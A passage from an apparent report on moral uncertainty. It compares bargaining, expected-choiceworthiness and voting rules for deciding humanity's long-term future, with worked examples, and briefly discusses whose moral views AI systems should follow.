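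The formula needs no exchange rate. If we multiply all the first view's numbers by ten, every option's product grows by the same factor, so the same option wins. If we add a constant to them, it cancels out when we subtract u₁(d). The choice depends on the proportion by which each view's gain rises or falls. Kaczmarek and colleagues use this to resist fanaticism. A religion on which saving a soul is astronomically better than saving a life gets no extra influence from the size of that difference.

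Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version also passes the test about splitting a view into variants, at least when the variants are identical, because two copies with credences of 0.2 and 0.3 have the same effect as one view with 0.5. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the exponents, since credence already determines how much each representative starts with, and their version can fail the test. Suppose two representatives can divide 12 extra units of resources, and on both views each unit is as useful as the last. They take 6 each. If we split one view into two identical copies, the product contains that view's gain twice, so that view gets 8 units and the other gets 4.

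### Equal credence, unequal shares

Suppose the assembly is dividing a large number of star systems between two views with equal credence. On the linear view, value is proportional to the share x that goes to it. On the square-root view, value is the square root of the remaining share, so a quarter of the systems yields half of the possible value. If the talks fail, each view gets 0.

With equal credences, we can drop the exponents and maximize x × √(1 − x). This product is highest where its square, x² − x³, is highest. Setting the slope, 2x − 3x², to zero gives x = 2/3. So the linear view gets two-thirds of the systems and the square-root view gets one-third.

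Moving from there to equal shares would raise the value on the square-root view by 22% but lower it on the linear view by 25%, so the product would fall. Equal shares aren't clearly fairer, though, because they would achieve 50% of the maximum on the linear view and 71% on the square-root view. Giving the linear view about 62% of the systems would achieve about 62% of the maximum on both. Giving the views equal say could mean equalizing either resources or results.

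Lloyd objects to departures of this kind. If value on the banker's health view is the square root of its share, and failed talks would lead to a lottery for the whole budget, the Nash solution gives health only about half the money, even though the banker has 60% credence in that view. A square-root scale represents aversion to risk, and Lloyd sees no reason why a view's attitude to risk should reduce its share. A defender could reply that extra money achieves less and less according to the health view.

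### What happens if the talks fail

The views don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities for this "disagreement point", including a lottery to pick one view that decides everything, the worst available result for each view, and doing nothing. They would choose whichever gives the most satisfactory results overall. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead use the proportional split, because they think of each representative as already owning a fair share.

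The next table shows how the disagreement point affects the division of the star systems. The credences are equal throughout.

| If the talks fail | Linear view's share | Square-root view's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both views get nothing | 67% | 33% |
| A coin toss gives one view everything | 63% | 37% |
| Each view keeps half | 50% | 50% |
| Only the linear view keeps anything, a quarter | 75% | 25% |
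| Only the square-root view keeps anything, a quarter | 41% | 59% |

A view does better in the bargain if it has less to lose when bargaining fails. The disagreement point therefore has much the same role here as the exchange rate has under MEC, and people with different moral views will disagree about it for similar reasons. Someone who thinks people should leave star systems alone would reject even the proportional split as a starting point, because it assumes that a view can be entitled to use them.

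The disagreement point can also bring back fanaticism. Suppose a view with 99% credence scores Garden at 1 and Expansion at 0, while a view with 1% credence scores them at 0 and 1. If both views score failing to agree at 0, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 99% chance of Garden. If the majority view instead scores failing to agree at −100, the solution is Expansion for certain. On the majority view, Expansion is 100 points better than failing to agree, so switching to Garden would raise that view's gain by only 1% while wiping out the minority view's gain.

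Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the bargaining approach is more resistant to fanaticism than MEC but "not completely immune". They say it is unclear whether the cases that worry people meet the condition. In the 2019 manuscript, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave open whether bargaining is better or worse than a version of MEC that normalizes the views.

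### Gains from trade

People who hold different views can also make deals with each other directly. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange of goods or services after which both sides think the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, one person might start recycling if another stops dropping litter.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such trades could achieve an enormous amount in the long run. They imagine a society in which most people have common-sense moral views and a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the utilitarians settled every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

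Equal shares would be wasteful in such a case. Suppose there are a thousand galaxies, and one is enough for 99% of the possible value on the common-sense view. Dividing them equally would achieve only 50% of the possible value on the total view. Giving the utilitarians 999 galaxies would achieve 99.9%, while losing at most 1% of the possible value on the common-sense view. People with common-sense views could ask for something in return, such as earlier access to resources near home.

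Some groups with different views could also share resources instead of dividing them. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Both groups would prefer this to having half the resources each if it achieved 80% of the maximum possible value on each view, but not if it achieved only 40%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much smaller gains when, on both views, value rises in proportion to resources, because each group will probably want to use everything in its own very specific way. Similar views may be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two people who care about worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

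Trade also depends on political conditions, since a majority could ban something that it doesn't value but a minority values highly. Timing matters too, because some people bargaining today might be satisfied with goods they would soon have enough of. Once they were very rich, they might want ever more resources and bargain much harder.

### When a share isn't enough

Getting a share of the galaxies does little for people who care about what happens in all of them. Suppose each half of the reachable region could support lives with 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Supporters of the total view settle one half, producing a net value of 90. People who care only about preventing suffering get the other half and leave it empty, but owning it does nothing to prevent the 10 units of suffering in the settled half.

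But they could offer to trade. Suppose that preventing all the suffering in one half would reduce happiness there by 20 units. The total view's supporters wouldn't do this on their own, because the net value would fall from 90 to 80. But they would agree to it in exchange for the other half, since two halves without suffering are worth 160. The deal benefits both sides as long as prevention reduces happiness by less than 55 units in each half.

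The people who want to prevent suffering are in a much weaker position if their view has only 1% of the credence. Offering their 1% of the region can secure a complete end to suffering only if this requires giving up less than about 11 units in each half. Even without a deal, the total view's supporters would give up as many as 10. Proportional division therefore gives a low-credence view very little power to prevent something its supporters regard as terrible, even though it lets other low-credence views do well within their own territory.

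Dividing resources poses a more basic problem for the stewardship view, which opposes people leaving the Earth. The assembly can divide other star systems among the views only if people leave. Giving supporters of stewardship a share of those systems does not compensate them for that decision, because they think nobody should have made it.

### Choices that can't be divided

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flood that traps ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. The decision-maker is unsure whether canaries count as much as giraffes. Using all the available bricks to block one shaft would save the animals inside and drown the others. Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill them all. Blocking neither would save six giraffes and twelve canaries, which on both views is better than tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block. The representatives would therefore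 agree to leave both open.

If there is no such compromise, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker could either actually hold a lottery with chances equal to the credences or, as in the moral parliament, take the option most likely to win it. The three philosophers disagree about lotteries. In a case where the result might require killing someone, one finds randomizing plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

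Lloyd points out that holding a separate lottery for each of many small indivisible units would come close to dividing them proportionally. This doesn't help with a decision people can make only once, such as whether to begin settling the galaxy.

If both views hold that value is proportional to resources, the Nash solution treats an equal split and a coin toss for all the resources as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a charitable budget would be just as happy to toss a coin for it. Lloyd isn't sure he shares their reaction. I think the difference matters a great deal for the long-term future, because a coin toss would leave one view with nothing.

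As with motions in a parliament, the result also depends on whether the representatives consider decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be all the plans a person can decide on now. That seems reasonable for one person with two decisions to make, but it is harder to apply to an assembly, whose ability to settle matters for later generations depends on institutions it may still be designing.

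### Threats

After a trade, both sides are glad the other was there to trade with, but the same isn't true after a threat. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

A threat can change a bargain even if nobody carries it out. In the star-system example, suppose the linear view's supporters credibly threaten that, if the talks fail, they will do something as bad on the square-root view as owning every system would be good. That view's disagreement point falls from 0 to −1, and the Nash solution now gives the linear view eight-ninths of the systems instead of two-thirds. A philosopher designing an imaginary negotiation can prevent this by choosing a different disagreement point, but real groups with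 opposing views would need some way to enforce that choice.

Threats could destroy much of the value of the future if people carry them out. Suppose that, on some view, using resources to cause suffering does 50 times as much harm as the same resources could do good. If 2% of all resources went towards carrying out threats, the harm would slightly outweigh the good done with the other 98%.

In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if carried-out threats took up a small but meaningful share of resources, a mostly great future would be likely only on views where value has an upper limit, good and bad things count towards a single total, and bad things don't weigh much more heavily than good ones. If people could prevent such threats, trade would fall short only on views where value keeps rising in proportion to resources. They say they haven't studied threats in depth and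 aren't sure that a legal system to prevent them would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They also point out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

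## Do these methods favour widely held views?

So far this report has treated the world assembly as a single agent with given credences. A real assembly needs a way to set them. If it does so by counting supporters, a popular view gains influence before anyone applies a rule. A popular view can also gain from the rule itself if the rule favours whatever has the most credence.

### From headcounts to credences

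Philosophers designed these methods for one person, whose credence in a view may not depend on its popularity. She can have a credence of 0.9 in a view that nobody else holds. An assembly has to combine its members' credences, and the simplest way is to average them. If each member is certain of some view, the average credence in a view is the share of members who hold it. Szabo and Modgil use population shares as credences in *Accounting for Context*, where a population split evenly between deontology and consequentialism yields a credence of 0.5 in each.

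Averaging members' credences hides whether they are in doubt or disagree with each other. Suppose the credences average 0.5 in the total view and 0.5 in the average view. MEC then selects Cluster, which scores 55 on both views. If every member has credence 0.5 in each view, any member who follows MEC would also choose Cluster. If half the members are certain of the total view and half are certain of the average view, none would choose Cluster, because each could choose a future that scores 90 on their own view. Cluster may still be a decent compromise in that case, but it doesn't reflect doubt, because every member is certain.

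One argument for averaging credences is that we should give weight to the opinions of our peers. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 in the total view, and a colleague who is just as careful and well informed has 0.1. If you have no reason to trust yourself more than her, you should arguably both move to 0.5. If you give equal weight to a hundred such colleagues, you end up at the group's average. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make the more general claim that moral uncertainty is the rational response to disagreement between reasonable people and between theories. Their claim doesn't imply that your credence in a view should match the share of people who hold it. Lewis Ross observes, in the abstract quoted in LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), that philosophers are notoriously reluctant to defer to each other's work.

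Even if other people's opinions are evidence, the number of people who hold a view may greatly overstate or understate the evidence for it. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Suppose there are only two views, equally likely to be right at the outset, and 60 out of 100 people favour the first.

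| What we assume about the 100 people | Credence the first view should get |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently and has a 55% chance of being right | 98% |
| All follow one of five independent teachers, who are split three to two and are each 55% likely to be right | 55% |
| Each judges independently and has a 45% chance of being right | 2% |

None of these assumptions supports a credence of 60%. The second row shows why it matters whether people got their opinions from the same sources. A hundred people who learned their morality from five teachers provide only as much evidence as the teachers do. Steingrüber and Baum write that real voters almost never satisfy the theorem's original conditions, although weaker versions exist. They add that the theorem could equally be used to support a vote among experts. They also write that it assumes the question has a correct answer, which someone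 uncertain about the nature of morality may doubt.

The third row describes a society whose members share a moral blind spot. Slavery was legal and widely accepted in many societies for much of recorded history. If one of these societies had set its credences by counting how many people held each view, it would have given very little weight to the case against slavery, and asking more people would not have helped.

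Headcounts give no weight to views that nobody holds yet. Utilitarianism as an explicit theory is no more than several hundred years old, according to *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, so a credence based on a medieval survey would have been zero. Under MEC, a view with zero credence has no influence, however high its stakes are. A person can reserve some credence for moral views that no one has formulated, but she can't say what they recommend.

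The choice of a future also affects who will exist to hold views. In Expansion, most people would live on other worlds, and many of them would presumably be glad that their ancestors left the Earth. If the assembly counts their opinions, it favours Expansion because of supporters who will exist only if it chooses Expansion. If it counts only people alive now, it ignores nearly everyone the decision affects.

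### Asking different people

The best-known count of how many philosophers hold each moral theory comes from a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. Nearly 1,800 philosophers, mainly in North America, Europe and Australasia, responded to the 2020 edition. In comments quoted in Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, Bourget and Chalmers note that philosophers use the popularity of views among their colleagues to justify which ones to take seriously. The 2020 figures below are from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, and the 2009 figures are as quoted in *How Good Is NLP?* (2021).

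| Theory accepted or leaned towards | 2020, counting people who chose more than one | 2020, counting only people who chose one | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% | 25.9% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% | 23.6% |

Virtue ethics is last in the 2009 column and first in the others, but PhilPapers warns against comparing the two surveys directly because their populations and parameters differ. Even within the 2020 survey, the order of deontology and consequentialism depends on how we count. If virtue ethics doesn't settle a choice on which the other two theories conflict, following the more popular of those two leads to opposite choices in the two 2020 columns. About a third of respondents also gave some other answer, which has to be either converted into credence in some view or left out.

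In the trolley problem, 63% of the same philosophers would switch the trolley to save five people, killing one, and 13% would not. Only 22% would push a man off a footbridge to save five, while 56% would not. If we counted everyone who favours the sacrifice as a consequentialist and left out those who gave other answers, consequentialism would get a credence of 83% from the switch case and 28% from the footbridge case. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* cautions against this kind of inference. People who choose to maximize well-being unusually often may be deontologists who think the duty not to harm is easy to outweigh.

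The public is harder to survey about moral theories, because *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* points out that there is little reason to think people outside philosophy use explicit ones. Researchers can ask about cases instead. Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?* describes a study in which people in different cultures ranked three trolley cases in the same order. Philosophers rank the switch and footbridge cases the same way. But cultures differed in how strongly they endorsed the sacrifice in each case, and endorsement was higher where people have more freedom to choose their relationships. The order is therefore fairly stable across populations, but the proportions of people who endorse each sacrifice, which a rule would use as credences, vary.

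Surveys also differ in the views they offer. Dinkel and Lingwall (2026) tested the preferences of almost 1,000 workers in a nationally representative survey, and included ethical egoism alongside utilitarianism, a deontological principle and virtue ethics. The PhilPapers question doesn't list egoism, so an assembly that relied on it would have no figure for that view. Even surveys that ask about egoism may undercount its followers. In the German consumer survey reported in *Willingness to pay and moral stance*, people tended to describe themselves as altruistic, which the researchers attribute to a flattering self-image.

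The verdict can depend on whose credences the assembly uses, as the example of religion shows. In the PhilPapers survey, 19% of philosophers accept or lean towards theism, whereas most of the world's people belong to a religion. Suppose, unrealistically, that all theists think God wants people to stay on the Earth and so favour Garden, while everyone else favours Expansion by 70 to 30. If the assembly takes its credences from philosophers and picks the option with more credence, Expansion wins by 57 to 43. Garden wins if the assembly instead takes its credences from a population with more than about 29% theists.

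### Credences for AI systems

Researchers who want AI systems to act on moral views must decide whose views to use. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a system that generates ethical judgements based on common moral opinions. Its developers compared this to reporting the results of a social survey, and said that they would need further arguments to show that everyone should follow the dominant opinions.

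Steingrüber and Baum examine whether such arguments exist. They contrast "epistocratic" approaches, which rely on moral theories or experts, with democratic ones, in which the people affected decide. Since nobody can prove which moral constraints on an AI system are correct, supporters of the democratic approach hope to make the constraints legitimate by giving everyone affected a say. MEC is a rival to this idea because designers may not need public approval if a good rule for moral uncertainty can justify the constraints. That justification is only as strong as the case for the rule. MEC also can't replace a public vote until someone supplies the credences, and experts and the public would probably supply different ones.

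Democratic approaches have a similar gap, because a free and equal vote rests on moral assumptions that some of the people affected may reject. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, and making sure people can choose between AI systems with different values. Someone whose shopping assistant refuses to buy meat could then use another one. This safeguard is sensible for shopping, but it doesn't help an assembly that can choose only one long-term future.

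Szabo and Modgil start from population shares but would adjust them to the circumstances. In their example, a firefighting robot like the one described by Szabo and colleagues is in a hospital under blockade, where it can save either scarce insulin in one room or an unconscious patient in another. Utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and deontology with 0.4. The robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian estimate of the insulin's value is unreliable. One of their formulas multiplies utilitarianism's credence for the insulin room by 0.1 and rescales both credences to add up to 1. Utilitarianism falls to 0.13 and deontology rises to 0.87, although most of the population prefers utilitarianism.

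Because the credences can differ between options, MEC can now reject the option that every theory ranks highest. Suppose one form of utilitarianism scores the insulin room at 1 and the patient's room at 0, and a second form scores them at 4 and 3. Both rank the insulin room higher. But if their credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room, the expected scores are 2.2 for the insulin room and 2.61 for the patient's room, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in every subgroup reverses in the whole, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. It seems a serious one, since the robot does what neither theory recommends. They also prove that suitable contextual factors can turn any positive starting credences into any others, so whoever chooses the factors could override the headcount completely.

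The questions used to learn people's values can distort the count too. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study the common practice of making people choose between two outputs. Someone may want both to save as many people as possible and to protect her family. If she must choose between a thousand strangers and her mother, her answer may be arbitrary, and it hides the conflict between her values. Another person may want a rule that doesn't place most of its harms on one group. That concern is about the whole pattern of decisions, so answers about single cases can miss it. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

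### When a view comes in several versions

Even when people agree on the credences, a rule can penalize a widely held view because its supporters disagree about details. In Newberry and Ord's case against My Favourite Theory, the rule follows egoism, which has 10% credence, over ten variants of utilitarianism with 9% each, even when all ten forbid what egoism requires.

*My Favourite Option*, the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible, avoids this mistake when the variants agree about the choice. Suppose instead that each variant has a different favourite option, which it scores at 100. It scores the other variants' favourites at 99 and the egoist option at 0. Egoism scores its own option at 100 and all the others at 0. Suppose also that each view permits only its favourite and, for MEC, that a point is worth the same on every view.

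| Rule | Ten variants with the same favourite | Ten variants with different favourites |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Egoist option | Egoist option |
| My Favourite Option | Utilitarian option | Egoist option |
| Plurality voting | Utilitarian option | Egoist option |
| Proportional chances, with a real lottery | 90% chance of the utilitarian option | 90% chance of one of the ten utilitarian options |
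| MEC | Utilitarian option | A utilitarian option |

When the favourites differ, each utilitarian option has a 9% chance of being permissible and gets 9 votes out of 100. The egoist option wins with a 10% chance and 10 votes. Newberry and Ord's parliament also selects it if the delegates propose no other compromise, because the utilitarian vote splits as the vote for two versions of Garden did. Under MEC, each utilitarian option scores 0.09 × 100 + 0.81 × 99, or 89.19, while the egoist option scores 10. Egoism would win only if its unit were about nine times as large.

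In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) isn't very worried by the splitting objection, given his and Torpman's rule for when two views count as one. MacAskill had objected to that rule with the case of someone almost certain of prioritarianism but unsure how much extra weight to give people who are worse off. Each possible weight counts as a separate view, so My Favourite Theory could select utilitarianism even if the person has very little credence in it. Gustafsson replies that if these versions of prioritarianism clearly belong together, there must be a good way of grouping views, and My Favourite Theory can use it. If they don't, he thinks a bias against views with an arbitrary constant "may be founded", because arbitrariness is a defect in a moral theory.

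This second reply counts the same defect twice. A person who is 90% confident in prioritarianism has already taken its arbitrariness into account. My Favourite Theory then reduces the view's influence again because she is unsure of the details. Tarsney's coarse-grained variant, which Gustafsson also describes, pools views whose values are comparable and follows the pool with the most credence. Ten forms of utilitarianism would probably form one pool and beat egoism. But a view's influence then depends on how many others it resembles closely enough for comparison.

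Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory for a different reason, which applies when opinion is shifting. Suppose the assembly has a credence of 0.5 in each of two views and will soon hear an argument that raises one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between an option worth 5 on the favoured view and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory selects the option worth 5 and 1, whichever view is ahead. Whichever view is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so following the theory has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each view. Always choosing the option worth 4 would therefore be better on both views. Gustafsson shows that My Favourite Option and variance normalization can lead to the same kind of loss.

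MEC can have the opposite bias, since a rare view with high enough stakes can outweigh popular ones. Newberry and Ord's example is a view on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. My Favourite Theory would ignore that view unless it had at least as much credence as any other. Szabo and colleagues' trimmed mean and median fall between these extremes, since they limit the influence of a rare view's extreme scores. So whether popularity helps a view depends on the rule, and under some rules also on whether its supporters agree about the details.

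### Is it fair to follow the evidence?

A defender of these methods could say that giving more influence to views with more credence isn't a bias, because credences should reflect the evidence and a view with better evidence deserves more influence. Equal say is compatible with weighting views in this way.

This is a good reply for one person who has weighed the arguments carefully, but it is much less convincing when credences are set by headcount. Suppose 10 of the assembly's 100 members support stewardship, and then 10 young people raised in stewardship families join. The view's share rises from 10% to 18%, though nobody has offered a new argument. A credence that followed the evidence would hardly change. Over centuries, differences in birth rates could shift the assembly's credences a lot without anyone learning anything about morality.

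The reply also doesn't justify every way of using credences. If the evidence makes one view 51% likely and another 49% likely, it hardly supports letting the first decide everything, as My Favourite Theory does. MEC weights each view by its credence, so it fits the reply better, but its results also depend on the exchange rate between the views, which the evidence for them doesn't determine.

Some people will deny that agreement is evidence. A believer who thinks God revealed the truth to a small community expects most people to be wrong. Someone who thinks eating meat is a grave wrong may suspect that meat-eaters' opinions are biased by their habits. To answer either of them, the assembly would have to judge how reliable people are about morality. It can't check people's record without assuming which of their moral judgements were correct.

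## What happens to views that rank without magnitudes or leave futures unranked?

MEC requires a moral view to rank every pair of options, fix the ratios between differences in choiceworthiness, and share a unit with the other views. The three utilitarian views that Moorhouse and MacAskill compared rank every pair of futures and fix these ratios, so only the unit was in dispute. Stewardship does not fix these ratios, and some other views leave pairs of futures unranked.

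A view's ratios normally come from how it ranks gambles, which works only if the ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. MacAskill and colleagues note that those axioms sometimes conflict with common-sense intuition, so a non-consequentialist view designed to fit common sense may violate them and so lack ratios.

### Counting places in a ranking

MacAskill and colleagues use voting theory to handle views that rank options without magnitudes, because elections also combine rankings. In one of their cases, a judge called Julia is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him today. She could also call a retrial, which would postpone the acquittal and make a riot much less likely.

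| View | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.35 | convict | retrial | acquit |
| Common-sense | 0.34 | retrial | acquit | convict |
| Deontological | 0.31 | acquit | retrial | convict |

Under My Favourite Theory, she convicts him. Yet she is certain that a retrial is at least the second-best option, and she thinks it almost as likely as a conviction to be the best. The *Borda rule* takes this into account. On each view, an option gets a point for every option below it, and we add up its points across the views, weighted by her credence in each. (The full definition also subtracts a point for every option above it, which can change the winner only when a view ranks some options equally.) The retrial wins with 1.34 points, against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

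Voting theorists often prefer *Condorcet methods*, which always elect an option that would beat each of the others head to head. These methods would also select the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because increasing credence in a view can change the choice to an option that the view ranks lower. In their example, a military commander has four plans and some credence in each of five moral views. A popular Condorcet method selects plan D. When her credence in the fifth view rises from 1/16 to 1/4 and her other credences shrink in proportion, the method switches to plan B, which the fifth view ranks below D. MacAskill and colleagues call the principle that forbids this *Updating Consistency*. It is a modest requirement of fairness, and the Borda rule meets it when every view is ordinal.

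The Borda rule does not favour compromises. If the assembly has half its credence in a view that ranks Garden above Cluster and Cluster above Expansion, and half in a view that ranks them in reverse, all three futures get one point. Someone might favour Cluster because neither view ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues accept the tie because they treat risk neutrality as the default for ordinal views as well as for MEC.

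### A slightly worse version of an option

Suppose we have 0.6 credence in View 1, which ranks future A above future B, and 0.4 credence in View 2, which ranks B above A. A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add a third future, B2, which both views rank just below B.

| View | Credence | A | B | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| View 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

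B now wins, although both views still rank A and B as they did before and nobody would choose B2. B gains a point on each view for ranking above B2, while A gains one only on View 1.

MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size, as they do in variance voting, so that the result doesn't depend on how finely we divide the options. An option's score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it.

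This works for exact copies. If A and B each have a size of 0.5, and B splits into two versions that tie on both views, A wins however the versions share B's size. But B2 is slightly worse than B, so if each has a size of 0.25, B scores 0.15, A scores 0.10, and B still wins. A wins only if B2's size is below 0.2. A member of the assembly who favours Garden could therefore help it by proposing a second Garden with one fewer nature reserve, unless the others agree that the new version takes up very little of the space of options.

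### Mixing rankings with magnitudes

Most people have some credence in views that give magnitudes and some in views that don't. One natural procedure works in stages. It combines comparable interval-scale views by MEC, adds incomparable ones by variance voting, and brings in the ordinal views last, using the Borda rule. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because of cases like this one:

| View | Credence | A | B | C |
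|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | 4/9 | best | second | worst |
| Interval-scale 1 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Interval-scale 2 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The two interval-scale views share a unit, and together they rank C first. Their combined credence of 5/9 exceeds the ordinal view's 4/9, so C wins. If the decision-maker then loses all her credence in the view that scores A at 20, the ordinal view has 4/7 of the credence and A wins. A therefore wins only after she stops believing a view that ranks it first.

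MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to combine all views in one step. They turn each ordinal view's ranking into Borda scores, rescale these to the same variance as the other views, and choose the option with the highest credence-weighted sum. Views that share a unit are rescaled as a group to preserve the comparison between them.

To apply this to the world assembly, suppose it has a credence of 0.5 in the total view, 0.3 in the average view and 0.2 in stewardship, which ranks Garden first, Cluster second and Expansion last. The total view scores Garden at 10, Cluster at 55 and Expansion at 90, and the average view scores them at 90, 55 and 10. We treat the views as incomparable and the futures as equal in size.

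| Scores for stewardship | Garden | Cluster | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stewardship left out) | 0.98 | 1.34 | 1.47 |
| 2, 1 and 0 (Borda) | 1.47 | 1.59 | 1.47 |
| 10, 1 and 0 | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.47 |

With Borda scores, stewardship changes the winner from Expansion to Cluster. The scores 10, 1 and 0 express the same ranking, but with them the assembly selects Expansion, which stewardship ranks last. Borda scores make the step from Garden to Cluster as large as the step from Cluster to Expansion. A supporter of stewardship denies that these steps have sizes, yet the sizes assigned to them determine whether her view changes the winner.

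MacAskill and colleagues say explicitly that Borda scores are only a device for reaching a decision and don't represent how choiceworthy an option is on an ordinal view. This answers the objection that the scores misdescribe the view, but it doesn't explain why the device is fair. Treating the steps between ranked options as equal is the obvious choice when the steps have sizes we know nothing about, but it is less obvious when they have no sizes at all.

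Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, calls adding information to a view in this way "making things up". He grants that the Borda rule has a better claim than its rivals to be the natural way to do it, but he thinks it gives some views far too much weight. Suppose ten ordinal views rank a million options, and all ten agree that the same hundred are better than the rest. Nine views rank all the bad options in detail, while the tenth treats them as equally bad. Tarsney says the tenth view's favourite is then guaranteed to win, even if that view has only 1% of the credence.

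That overstates the problem, because the other nine views can still prevail if they agree strongly enough. But by my calculation the tenth view gets about 58 times as much weight per unit of credence as each of the others. With 1% of the credence it has over a third of the influence on the choice among the good options, and with 10% it has about 87%. It gets this extra weight because it is indifferent between options that nobody would choose. As Tarsney acknowledges, the objection is much weaker if we fix the weights once over all possible options instead of for each decision.

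### Futures that a view leaves unranked

An *incomplete* view leaves some pairs of options unranked. Two unranked options are not equally good, since a small improvement to one wouldn't make it better than the other. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of choosing between becoming an excellent clarinettist and an excellent philosopher. On a mildly incomplete view, neither of these careers is better, though an outstanding career in music is still better than a mediocre one in philosophy. On a radically incomplete view, two kinds of value can never be traded off, so the options in almost every important choice are unranked.

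This problem especially affects choices about the long-term future. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, describes a person-affecting view on which one population is better than another only if it contains exactly the same people and they have higher average well-being. Garden and Expansion would contain different people, so on this view neither is better, and they aren't equally good.

If one view assigns no number to an option, MEC's weighted sum is undefined, however small the credence in that view. Since almost everyone should have some credence in some radically incomplete view, MEC could give no guidance on nearly every decision. MacAskill calls this *infectious incomparability*.

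One response is to assign numbers to the unranked options in every way that respects the rankings the view does contain, and calculate expected value each time. If A comes out ahead of B every time, A is more appropriate. This deals with mild incompleteness, because the gaps are small. It fails for radical incompleteness, as MacAskill and colleagues show with a person who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism. Her remaining 0.01% is in a view on which no two people's well-being can be compared. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache, which on utilitarianism are worth 1,000,000 and 1. The incomplete view is consistent with scoring the lives at 1 and the headache at a trillion. With those numbers, preventing the headache has an expected value of about 100 million and saving the lives about 1 million. Other numbers give the opposite result, so the rule doesn't rank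 the two options.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that a view which allows so few comparisons between people shouldn't be assumed to share a unit with utilitarianism. They instead rescale each filled-in version to have the same variance as utilitarianism. A gap of a trillion then counts for no more than any other large gap, and saving the lives is the best option on every version.

The remedy depends on the incomplete view having little credence. Suppose the assembly must choose between Garden and Expansion. It has a credence of 0.45 in the total view, which ranks Expansion higher, 0.35 in the average view, which ranks Garden higher, and 0.2 in the person-affecting view, which doesn't rank them. With only two options, rescaling gives the same gap to every view that ranks one above the other. If we complete the person-affecting view in favour of Garden, Garden wins by 0.55 to 0.45, and if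 we complete it in favour of Expansion, Expansion wins by 0.65 to 0.35. The rule therefore doesn't rank either future above the other, and both count as appropriate.

A supporter of the total view could complain that a view with 0.2 of the credence has cancelled her lead even though it doesn't favour Garden. She might prefer to count the person-affecting view as abstaining, in which case Expansion wins. But that would treat the view the same as one on which the two futures are equally good, and its supporters deny that they are. Neither treatment is clearly neutral, because letting the view cancel the lead leaves the choice to whoever is in a position to act, while counting it as abstaining gives the choice to the larger of the remaining views.

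Rescaling can also erase agreement between views. In an objection that MacAskill and colleagues report, Tarsney compares ordinary hedonistic utilitarianism with a view that values both pleasure and beauty but holds that they can never be weighed against each other. The two views seem to agree about the value of pleasure, so it is odd to treat them as incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues aren't wholly convinced, but suggest that we could give pleasure and beauty the same variance within the incomplete view and keep the shared unit for pleasure. But that would set a trade-off between pleasure and beauty, which the incomplete view rules out.

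### If nothing is better than anything else

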